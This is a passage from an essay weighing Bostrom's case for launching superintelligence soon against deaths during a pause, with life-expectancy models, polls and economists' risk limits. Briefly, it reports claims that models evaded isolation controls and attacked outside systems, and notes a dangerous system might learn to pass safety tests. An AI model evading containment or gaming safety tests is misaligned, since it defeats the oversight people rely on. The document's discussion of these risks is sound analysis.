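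McMahan's time-relative interest account, from *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), is another way to compare deaths. It measures how bad a death is by the good life the person loses, but discounts that loss when the person has only weak psychological ties to their future self, such as memories, plans and traits of character. This explains why a newborn's death might be less bad than a 20-year-old's, even though the newborn loses more years.

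On this account, the figure of 1,400 years carries much less weight, because after several centuries people might remember little of their present lives and care about quite different things. McMahan doesn't say how quickly these ties to the present self weaken. If they halved every 50 years, 1,400 years would count for about 70, as in the last row of the table. That is still a great deal to lose, and an 85-year-old with a clear mind would lose as much as a 20-year-old. Someone with advanced dementia would lose less, because a cure that regrew the brain might produce a person with hardly any connection to the patient.

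### Risking everyone's life to save some

Ordinary surgery is acceptable partly because the patient agrees to it and only the patient dies if it fails. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves this out. A failed launch of superintelligence would also kill healthy people and people who had refused the risk.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, and nobody has asked the families either. They regard anyone who would knowingly risk every life on Earth for a small chance of personal immortality as a villain.

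Requiring everyone's agreement to a risk would rule out too much. Governments allow cars and power stations, which kill people who never agreed to the risk, and they justify this by the benefits to nearly everyone and by laws that voters can change. A pause also imposes a risk, and an 85-year-old may not agree to wait. But people who want to go ahead can't assume that the dying agree with them, especially when a few companies, rather than voters, make the decision.

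A reader of Bostrom's paper on LessWrong raised a related objection. In Bostrom's simplest model, a launch would raise average life expectancy as long as the probability of catastrophe is below 97%. Bostrom notes in footnote 21 that this probability can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. The reader proposed a deal that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find this deal monstrous, but the model does not distinguish it from a 97% chance of killing everyone. The reader argued that the 97% chance is even worse, because under the deal the surviving 3% could at least have children and carry on.

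Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model measures only the effect on life expectancy, leaving out how the benefits are distributed and the possibility that each additional year is worth less than the one before. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. People who care about equality might also object that the 3% would flourish while everyone else was dead, even if a fair lottery had chosen the survivors.

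The reader was not satisfied, because launching at a high risk can also be optimal in Bostrom's more realistic models. If the risk starts at 50% and safety research cuts it by 5% a year, the best time to launch in one of them is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom's reply about life expectancy is correct, so it is a mistake to quote the 97% as his recommendation. His appeal to allowing progress defends only some of the people involved. A government that declines to ban AI might be allowing progress, but a company that switches on a superintelligence is doing something to everyone, and if they die, the company has killed them.

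The objection also applies to a pause, though less strongly. At the 2026 rate, about 318 million people would die during a five-year pause, and some of them might have lived if the technology had come sooner. A supporter of the pause accepts those deaths to protect everyone else. The supporter can reply that these people would die of diseases that nobody gave them, but that reply works only if killing is morally different from letting die.

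### Who should want speed, and who does

People differ in how much they would gain from an early launch. Suppose that launching now carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a successful launch saves everyone still alive. An 85-year-old would have an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch but only a 63% chance of living another five years, so a five-year delay would reduce their chances even if it removed the danger completely. A 20-year-old would do better to wait if five years of safety work lowered the risk by just 0.3 percentage points.

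Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier launch. The old and sick have less time to wait, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. He combines this with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This gives extra weight to the people who should prefer speed, so the best launch date for the world as a whole becomes earlier.

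Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left in which to wait, on average, because their shorter life expectancy outweighs their younger age. Concern for relatives doesn't clearly change the result either, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

The argument against delay is more convincing when applied to the old than to the poor. A catastrophe would kill people in every country at once, while a cure might take many years to reach the poorest, as HIV drugs did. People who would die before the cure reached their country would share the danger of an early launch without the medical benefit. Giving priority to the poor supports speed only if the cure reaches them quickly or if superintelligence improves their lives in other ways.

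In American polls, older people are no more eager for fast AI development than younger ones. In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 79% of adults aged 65 and over thought AI development was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Only 2% of all adults thought it was too slow. A second YouGov (2026) poll about three weeks later found that 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of older adults.

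Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February and found little support for going faster either, with 63% saying AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Pew Research Center (2026), which conducted the survey, reports that views on speed barely differed by age, with between 61% and 65% of every age group choosing "too quickly". Adults under 30 were more likely to expect AI to harm society over the next 20 years (48%) than those aged 50 and over (37%). Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that eight in ten voters in an earlier Fox News poll favored a careful approach, although the poll gave them staying ahead of countries like China as a reason to hurry.

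These results don't refute Bostrom, who was describing what would serve each group's interests, not what its members say they want. He notes that people may disagree about the risks, care about future generations, or misjudge their own interests. An 85-year-old may associate AI with chatbots and lost jobs, and may never have considered that it could cure aging.

The polls count against anyone who claims to speak for the old when opposing a pause. They are weaker evidence about the sick, because the published results compare people by age but not by health. A useful poll would ask seriously ill people and their families what chance of everyone dying they would accept to get a cure five years sooner.

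## How much safety a year of delay must buy

Premise 5, that the safety gained by a delay is not worth the deaths, can be tested partly by arithmetic. If only people now alive count, we can calculate how much safer a year of delay must make the launch to offset the deaths in that year.

### The king's extra week

In Bostrom's fable, the king orders another week of checks on the missile, although firing it at once would save 700,000 people. A miss would set the project back about four years, and 146 million people would die in that time.

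He was right if the week of checks lowered the chance of a miss by more than 700,000 divided by 146 million, or about half a percentage point. If the checks cut the chance from 3% to 2%, for example, they saved about 1.5 million lives in expectation, while 700,000 were lost to the delay. If the chance was only 0.4% to begin with, even perfect checks would have saved fewer lives than the delay lost.

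The king can use the same calculation to decide when to stop checking. Each additional week of checks would have to remove another half a point, but the engineers would have fewer mistakes left to find.

### The same sum for the whole world

A failed launch of superintelligence might leave nobody to try again, so the stake is 8.2 billion lives instead of four years' deaths. At the 2026 rate, about 63.6 million people die in a year, or 0.78% of everyone alive. A year's delay therefore breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.78 percentage points. A week's delay needs a reduction of only 0.015 points, roughly a thirtieth of what the king needed, because a failure would kill far more people.

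This figure assumes that the technology would prevent every death, that it is certain to work, and that a year of delay would postpone its arrival by a full year. Under weaker assumptions, the delay causes fewer deaths, so a smaller reduction in risk would offset them. If the technology could prevent only two-thirds of deaths, the break-even risk reduction is 0.52 percentage points. If it also has only a 30% chance of working, the break-even falls to 0.16 points, and if a year of delay also postpones its arrival by only six months, it falls to 0.08.

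Even on the slogan's assumptions, one of Barnett's two example delays is worthwhile and the other is not. A one-year delay that cuts risk by ten percentage points achieves about 13 times the break-even reduction, while a ten-year delay that cuts it by one point achieves about an eighth of the reduction needed to break even.

The break-even point also depends on how dangerous the launch is to begin with. Someone who dies while waiting for a launch that would have killed them anyway has lost very little. If p is the catastrophe probability today and h is the share of people who die in a year, a year's delay breaks even when it lowers p by about (1 − p) × h. With h at 0.78%, this gives:

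| Catastrophe probability today | Reduction needed in a year | As a share of today's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 points | 77% |
| 5% | 0.74 points | 15% |
| 10% | 0.70 points | 7% |
| 20% | 0.62 points | 3% |
| 50% | 0.39 points | 0.8% |

Much of the disagreement about a pause is about the risk in the first column. On these terms, someone who puts the risk at half a percent should refuse any year-long delay, because even removing all of that risk would not justify it. For someone who puts it at 20%, the delay is justified if safety researchers can remove a thirtieth of the risk in a year. These two people could agree about medicine, ethics and how quickly safety research advances, and still disagree about the pause.

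Doubts about the cure do much less to justify delay when we count years of life instead of lives. If no cure ever comes, delay takes no years from the dying, but a catastrophe would also take only about 40 years from each victim, instead of the 1,400 that Bostrom expects from a cure. With a 30% chance of a cure that gives everyone 1,400 years, the break-even reduction is 0.73 points counted in years, hardly less than with a certain cure, and 0.23 points counted in lives. Doubt lowers the figure in years substantially only when the chance of a cure is very small. At a 1% chance, it is 0.20 points.

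### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's timing paper is the most detailed attempt at this calculation. The writers Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2023 that building superintelligence was riskier than Russian roulette. Bostrom objects that a roulette player can stay safe by putting the gun down, whereas people who forgo superintelligence will still die of something else. He therefore prefers to compare the choice to a heart patient's decision about whether to have a dangerous operation.

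He is right that there is no safe option, but his patient expects to live only a few more months, while the average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. A closer comparison would be a hospital where one patient in 130 will die this year and the surgeon has to operate on every patient at once.

Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

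(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If medicine improves only enough to raise 40 years to 60, the limit drops to 33%. Bostrom also lets life become better as well as longer. If each later year is worth twice as much as a year now, the limits are 98.6% and 66.7%.

The limits are high because Bostrom's model compares building superintelligence with never building it. A patient might accept an operation with a 97% death rate if there would never be another chance, but still wait a month for a surgeon whose death rate is 50%. Few of Bostrom's opponents want superintelligence never to exist, and he notes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favor building it eventually, after a very long delay. The model is a reply to people who say that no large risk could ever be worth taking, but it can't be used to decide whether to wait a year.

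### Choosing a date

The second model does address waiting. Before the launch, everyone has the same constant mortality hazard m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch it falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and shrinks by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. If it falls by 10% a year, its continuous rate of decline r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. A person's life expectancy with a launch after t years is

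E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first part is the time that the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is 1,400 years multiplied by the chance of still being alive at the launch and then surviving it. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves fewer people alive to benefit. The best compromise is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ].

If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time to launch is now. An equivalent rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

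Suppose that the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives

t* = (1/0.105) × ln(0.5 × 0.130 / 0.0243) = 9.4 years.

By then the risk has dropped to 18.6%, and 21% of the people alive today have died. A given person has a 64% chance of living to see the launch and surviving it, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

If the risk starts at 20% instead, the best wait is about eight months, and it achieves almost nothing. The chance of survival rises from 80.00% to 80.01%, and life expectancy rises by ten months out of 1,120 years. Launching somewhat earlier or later would make very little difference. A LessWrong reader illustrated this by asking how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In this example, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They could still expect 1,008 years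 of life, and the risk at launch would be about 6%.

Bostrom gives the best waiting times for a wide range of cases, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
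| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

His own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. The same reader found the slip, and the formula bears the reader out.

Waiting times are short at the top and bottom of the table, because there is no reason to wait if safety research achieves nothing and the wait is soon over if it succeeds quickly. They are longest in between, since long waits make sense only when the danger is great and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

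The model's rule is to launch when the risk falls to a fixed level, and each year of progress brings the risk closer to that level. The recommended wait therefore gets shorter each year, instead of staying at three years and postponing the launch forever, as another reader feared.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of real preferences, one after another. With risk falling by 10% a year, they change the two examples as follows:

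| Model | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

With a 3% discount rate, a year of life counts for 3% less with each year that it lies in the future. Centuries of extra life therefore lose a much larger share of their value than the next few decades do. Discounted at 3%, 40 years of life expectancy is worth about 18 years and 1,400 is worth about 33, so in the choice between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom doesn't give the 44%, but it follows from his assumptions and agrees with his tables, in which nobody should ever launch at a 50% risk if safety research makes no progress.

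The prospect of a better life after the launch favors launching sooner. It can even reverse the effect of discounting, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But it can justify only so much haste, because the better that life would be, the more a person would lose by dying in the launch. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching would not be optimal in the model while the risk was above 34% and falling by 10% a year.

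Few people would stake their life on a coin toss that might double the time they have left. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom gives each additional year of life slightly less value than the one before, using estimates from health economics. This changes the dates moderately, partly because the estimates imply only mild risk aversion. Without discounting, they would lower the 97% limit only to 93%.

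### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

The models so far assume that somebody could launch superintelligence today and that safety research always advances at the same pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions. He separates the years before a sufficiently capable system exists from any pause between that point and full deployment. In the first period, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have the real system, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with their research, so he expects rapid progress that gradually slows.

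In a typical scenario, risk falls by 70% a year for the first three and a half months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% drops to about 14% by the end of the first stage and 10.5% by the end of the second. The third stage would remove only about half a percentage point a year. In Bostrom's model, the best time to end this pause is after the second stage, 1.3 years in. If the starting risk is 5%, the best time is after the first stage, and if it is 80%, after the third, 6.3 years in.

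The timing of the pause therefore matters more than its length. If developers are five years from the necessary capability and the risk is 20%, the best course in Bostrom's model is to shorten those five years as much as possible, then pause for 1.3 years before deployment. If they could skip all five years, they would launch 3.7 years sooner, even with the pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He chose the rates of progress for illustration, and a real pause might not produce similar ones.

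In his last model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. The risk could be any of seven values between 1% and 99%, all equally likely at first. Each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Several failures in a row are strong evidence of danger, but a single pass is only weak evidence of safety, because a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

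The developers can then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, which is better than fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing moves the average launch from 3.9 years after the system exists to about five, and cuts the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on the results. A dangerous system must also be unable to learn to pass them.

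### A death rate three times too high

Bostrom's 2.5% mortality hazard needs more scrutiny than it has received. He gets it from the 40 years that the average living person has left. If people died at a constant rate, this would mean that one person in 40 died each year, or about 205 million people, but the actual number is 63.6 million.

Bostrom's average is reasonable, but his model places too many deaths too early. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die several decades from now. In the model, they start dying at the full rate immediately. By 2050, 45% of the people now alive have died in the model, while UN projections imply about a fifth. Since each death before the launch counts as a loss of 1,400 years, whoever dies, the number of early deaths has a large effect on the answer.

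The table below puts more realistic death rates into Bostrom's formula, with risk falling by 10% a year. These results are not his. In the last column, the death rate among people now alive rises from 0.78% to about 1.2% over twenty years as they age, which is roughly what the UN projections imply.

| Catastrophe probability today | Bostrom's 2.5% | Constant 0.78% | Rising from 0.78% |
|---|---|---|---|
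| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20% | 8 months | 11 years | 9½ years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 24 years | 20 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, using the present death rate instead of Bostrom's hazard lengthens the best wait from eight months to nearly ten years. With the longer wait, a person's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it rises from 80% to about 86%. Any wait at all is worthwhile only if safety research cuts the risk by more than about 3% a year, compared with about 9% under Bostrom's hazard.

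This undermines his conclusion that the best delays are usually a few years at most, but the conclusion still holds in some cases. If the risk started at 20% and safety research halved it every year, the best delay would still be only about four years. The case for a short pause once the system exists also remains strong. In his phased scenario with a 20% risk, the best choice under the simple model is still to end the pause after 1.3 years at the present death rate, because progress after that is too slow.

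Hurrying to reach that point is harder to defend. If the risk starts at 50%, the first two stages of the pause would cut it to 26%. An extra year of research before the pause, at 5% progress, would lower the final risk by another 1.3 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, that is too little to make up for the deaths during the delay, which would take about 1.9 points. At the actual death rate, it is more than twice the 0.6 points required. His full model also includes impatience for a better life, which favors speed whatever the death rate.

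Bostrom thinks that if death rates change suddenly around the time that very capable AI appears, they are more likely to rise than to fall, because of new biological weapons, drone swarms or war. But a hazard of 2.5% would require deaths to more than triple from today's level, starting now, and the paper doesn't argue that they will.

The assumption of 1,400 years has attracted more criticism but matters less. Bostrom agreed with a reader that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily". Raising it to a million years would shorten the 9.4-year wait only to 9.1 years, because m₁ is already tiny compared with m₀. The reader had expected that change to make an immediate launch optimal in nearly every case. Once people can expect to live for many centuries, the timing depends on how many of them survive long enough to have such lives.

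### If aging medicine comes first

The two versions of the death-toll argument can work against each other. If researchers such as de Grey succeeded without superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting for it, and a long delay would do much less harm. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that will reduce the rate of age-related decline by 90%. It might then be best to spend 50 years making superintelligence safe, because a person's chance of dying in those 50 years would be lower than their chance of dying in ten years now.

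He also tests an extreme case, in which mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 as soon as a capable system exists. In the typical scenario, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the risk is 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 if the risk is 80%. The pauses would be longer still if the model did not discount the future by 3% a year.

A reader complained that Bostrom treats the possibility of treating aging without superintelligence as a side case, when he should have estimated its probability and built it into the main model. The complaint is fair, since so much of the paper's urgency comes from 170,000 deaths a day. Anyone who expects such treatments within twenty years should be willing to wait longer for superintelligence than most of the tables suggest. Another reader had recommended cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope that someone can revive them later. Bostrom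 replied that advances in cryonics would lengthen the best timeline for AI, but that advances against aging would be a better way to lengthen it, partly because hardly anyone signs up to be frozen.

### Häggström's objection

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, agrees with Bostrom that people should weigh the benefits of superintelligence along with the dangers, and that a well-behaved one would probably extend lives enormously. But he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. Its calculations leave out everyone not yet alive, even though Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. Häggström thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom answer any objection to its conclusions by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

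Bostrom said almost exactly that in reply to similar criticism on LessWrong. He wrote that he would not argue for the person-affecting view as the correct one, but that it was worth studying separately because it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. Philosophers often study views this way, and he has written several papers that start from the opposite assumption. But the paper sometimes goes beyond this limited aim, as when it calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only if future people don't count. Bostrom has also been inconsistent about how certain it is that an early launch would raise life expectancy. The version on his website calls this "clear", while the LessWrong version calls it "plausible".

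Häggström also notes, correctly, that launching immediately is sometimes optimal even when the risk is 95%, but this happens only in the simplest model and only when safety research makes no progress. With progress of 1% a year, the optimal choice in the same model is to wait 31 years.

Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom's models measure only how long and how well people live, while people also care about other things, such as whether humanity continues. He imagines asking ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000. He expects most of them to reject even 1%.

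Häggström offers no survey to support this. With the risk aversion from the health-economics estimates and 40 years left to live, Bostrom's cautious person would accept a 91% chance of immediate death in exchange for an expected 1,000 years of life if they survived. Adding the 3% discount rate lowers the figure to 35%. If Häggström is roughly right about how people would respond, these estimates don't describe their attitude to a gamble of this size. People's first answers to such a strange question may not be a good guide either, since many have never thought about what a longer healthy life would be like. Häggström's remaining complaint, that Bostrom never discusses whether people have consented, doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

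### How economists have set the limit

Other models give very different limits, mostly because they count different losses and gains. The closest to Bostrom's is a simple model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites. It weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits, such as nuclear war. In this model, the best time to launch is when one more year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as one more year of waiting would lower humanity's chance of survival.

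With risk falling by 10% a year, the following limits come from applying that rule to three different yearly hazards:

| What can go wrong during the wait | Yearly hazard | Launch when the risk reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out from another cause | 0.1% (illustrative) | 0.9% |
| A person dies, at the 2026 rate | 0.78% | 7% |
| A person dies, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 19% |

If the risk starts at 20%, someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years, while Bostrom's average person would wait a few months. Both use the same formula and differ only in which deaths they count against waiting.

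Economists usually start from income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long a planner who wants to maximize everyone's welfare should run an AI that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year. A 1% yearly risk adds up to 33% over 40 years. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, the best time to switch the AI off depends heavily on how fast extra income loses value as people get richer.

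Suppose that people value a year of life at six times their yearly income, and that launching AI would make them a hundred times richer. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, the gain would be worth a 43% risk of death. If extra income loses its value faster, so that welfare approaches a ceiling, even unlimited wealth might be worth only a 14% risk (using a standard curve with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2). Both figures assume that incomes would otherwise stay at today's level. If ordinary growth would make people rich anyway, AI adds less and justifies less risk. An extension of Jones's model by Houlden (2024) includes growth without AI, as well as the possibility that a pause or more investment makes AI safer.

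Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious result. They ask how much existential risk a planner would accept for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. If the planner is as risk-averse as they consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal, and might give up transformative AI altogether unless the risk of extinction could be reduced to zero. They find that this reverses only if welfare in a given year can rise without limit, and even then the planner would pay large sums for safety.

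The benefit in their paper is wealth, while the benefit in the death-toll argument is longer life. A limit on how good a single year can be doesn't limit how many years people can live. This is why the planner in Jones's model tolerates far more risk once AI can also reduce mortality. It also means that accelerationists have a stronger case when they argue from medicine rather than growth, provided that the medicine works.

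Ordinary science offers much smaller benefits. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. He considers the danger that faster science would help terrorists design deadly viruses sooner. He leaves out AI risk, partly because companies outside the academic system drive most AI progress. If there is no chance of civilization ending, he finds that faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to the yearly death rate, or about 12 million extra deaths a year, a fifth of the present toll.

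Clancy's limit applies to each year the danger lasts, so it can't be compared directly with a one-time risk at launch. But it is far lower than Bostrom's 97%, because another year of ordinary science makes people only a little healthier and richer, while the launch Bostrom describes adds more than a thousand years to each life. An accelerationist who expects less from the technology should accept a risk closer to Clancy's figure.

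Clancy used forecasts from a tournament with 170 participants to judge whether the real danger is below his limit. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were specialists in the subject. Both groups' forecasts of ordinary deaths were low enough to favor faster science. They disagreed much more about extinction, for which the specialists' yearly figure was about 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the specialists' figure makes faster science a mistake for anyone who values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' estimates.

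## What would happen during a pause

Bostrom assumes in his models that safety research keeps making superintelligence less dangerous during a pause, and that the people who die in the meantime had no other chance of survival. If the first assumption is wrong, a pause leads to deaths without any benefit. If the second is wrong, it leads to fewer deaths than the daily death toll suggests.

### Does time make AI safer?

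In an online forum exchange, one participant expected that a well-timed pause of about five years could cut the risk by half or more, because researchers would do far more safety work before anyone built the most dangerous systems. The other doubted that any delay, however long or well timed, would lower the risk by more than a tiny amount, but admitted giving little justification for this view. Barnett defends the second position.

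If a five-year pause halves the risk from launching superintelligence, the risk falls by about 13% a year. At the 2026 death rate, 3.8% of the people now alive would die during the pause. Even if superintelligence would certainly have saved them all, the pause improves the average person's chances as long as the risk starts above about 7%. If the risk starts at 20%, the average person's chance of living to the launch and surviving it rises from 80% to 87%, but if it starts at 2%, that chance falls from 98% to 95%. People who agree that a pause would halve the risk could therefore still disagree about whether to pause, because they estimate the starting risk differently.

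The participants also disagreed about how much extinction risk is worth accepting to avoid a year's delay. The doubter put the common-sense answer at nearly one percentage point, close to the 0.78 points that come from counting deaths. The supporter guessed 0.1 points, because most people care more about their children growing up than about defeating aging. A third participant thought governments would accept only 0.01 points.

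Nobody has paused AI development long enough to find out what researchers would do with the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks the basic case for slowing down is obvious. He argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that developers need enough time at each stage to make the next one safe, even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Some opponents of restraint admit that humanity might need it to survive, and Carlsmith replies that their plan, in that case, is to die.

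Critics worry that a pause would leave safety researchers with old models and theories they can't test. This is a serious problem if the dangers appear only in more capable systems. But during a halt to new training runs, researchers could still study existing models, which they don't yet know how to control reliably.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it, including how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing to hold it back. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, a year of waiting might remove a lot of risk or none, depending on what developers do in that time.

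Amodei expects enormous medical benefits from AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower gains in capability so that work on the risks could keep up. He also mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

He does not want to stop altogether. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, quotes him as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks the two countries would probably have to cooperate.

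### Early and late pauses

Bostrom expects a month of waiting to improve safety most just after a sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers could raise its capabilities gradually, look for failures at each step and build in oversight. An early pause improves safety less, and people who think it was pointless may refuse a second one when it would help more.

In a late pause, the dangerous system already exists. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, points out in *Stop!* (2026) that several leading companies have reported models evading the controls meant to isolate them and attacking outside systems. He wants developers to stop before they build anything more powerful. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September also began after a model had gained access to the internet. Competitors would also have the most reason to keep going at this stage, since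 they might be only months from the same capability.

A late pause also requires preparation. If governments start negotiating inspections only when the system is ready, they may spend the whole pause negotiating. Carlsmith therefore argues for "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow AI down before anyone knows whether a slowdown will be necessary. That would lead to far fewer deaths than a pause, because development could continue in the meantime.

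### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. In several of them, AI development continues elsewhere. Developers might go underground or move to less cooperative countries, and countries that had signed a treaty might cheat. An exemption for national security could shift AI research from companies to the military, with more emphasis on weapons and less public oversight.

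Another danger is an overhang, a buildup of unused technical progress. Suppose better chips and algorithms together make training four times as efficient each year. After three years without large training runs, the same budget would buy 64 times as much effective training, and the first new system might be suddenly far more capable than the last. People would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

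Other harms are political. Bad rules could burden safety researchers with paperwork, and warnings could lose credibility if nobody heeds them and no disaster follows. Some campaigners might turn violent, while AI companies might unite defensively and push safety researchers aside. A recession could make countries and groups more hostile to one another. Enforcing the pause might require so much control over people's activities that the world becomes more totalitarian. During the pause, people would remain exposed to the dangers of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.

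Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, and the fourteen harms can't simply be added together. A pause too weak to stop secret projects is unlikely to create a global police state. A pause that also stops progress in chips and algorithms leaves little overhang, but needs much more intrusive enforcement. Bostrom accepts that even a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting more money for safety research.

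Carlsmith shares several of these worries, above all that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also explains why even a well-run treaty might not last. Inspectors can track chips, because AI needs many of them and only a few companies supply them, but they can't easily detect a better algorithm. As algorithms improve, a hidden data center of the same size becomes more dangerous.

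### One company, one country or everyone

Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive. The company would use some of its lead to take extra precautions, and no new regulator would be needed. The pause would end when a competitor caught up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But he notes that no company clearly leads at present, and that any lead amounts to a few months.

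A national moratorium could last longer, and it would bring more bureaucracy and a greater risk that officials use AI to seize power. Bostrom thinks a moratorium would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it came from a mass movement against AI than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. Alternatively, a government could let companies proceed once they met safety standards, but those standards would be hard to write precisely enough.

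An international ban with effective inspections could avoid the military loophole. But it would stop development in every country, so it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. If enforcement were weak, the least cooperative states would continue alone. Bostrom suggests that a narrower agreement might avoid some of these problems. For example, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centers were idle.

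In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause that starts with one company and might spread. The company would stop its frontier training, move staff to safety and product work, and resume if nobody followed. Irving was answering the writer Scott Alexander. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that focus mainly on getting companies to stop by themselves. If more companies joined Irving's pause, more people could die because of the delay, but safety researchers would gain more time.

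Amodei wants a milder measure, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, because the waits add up over several models. But delaying one pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

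Counting 170,000 deaths for each day of those six weeks gives about 7 million, but two and a half days gives 425,000, and fewer after allowing for the chance that no cure appears. Safety researchers would also gain only two and a half days.

### Would development start again?

The AI researcher Katja Grace sees little danger that a pause would last extremely long. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. She compares those who worry about an extremely long pause to a person on fire who refuses help for fear of never getting warm again. She adds that the opposing view seems so odd to her that she may be missing something.

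Twenty days later, wolajacy argued that a pause would scare off investors and probably cause an AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest during which only the slower improvement of chips would drive progress.

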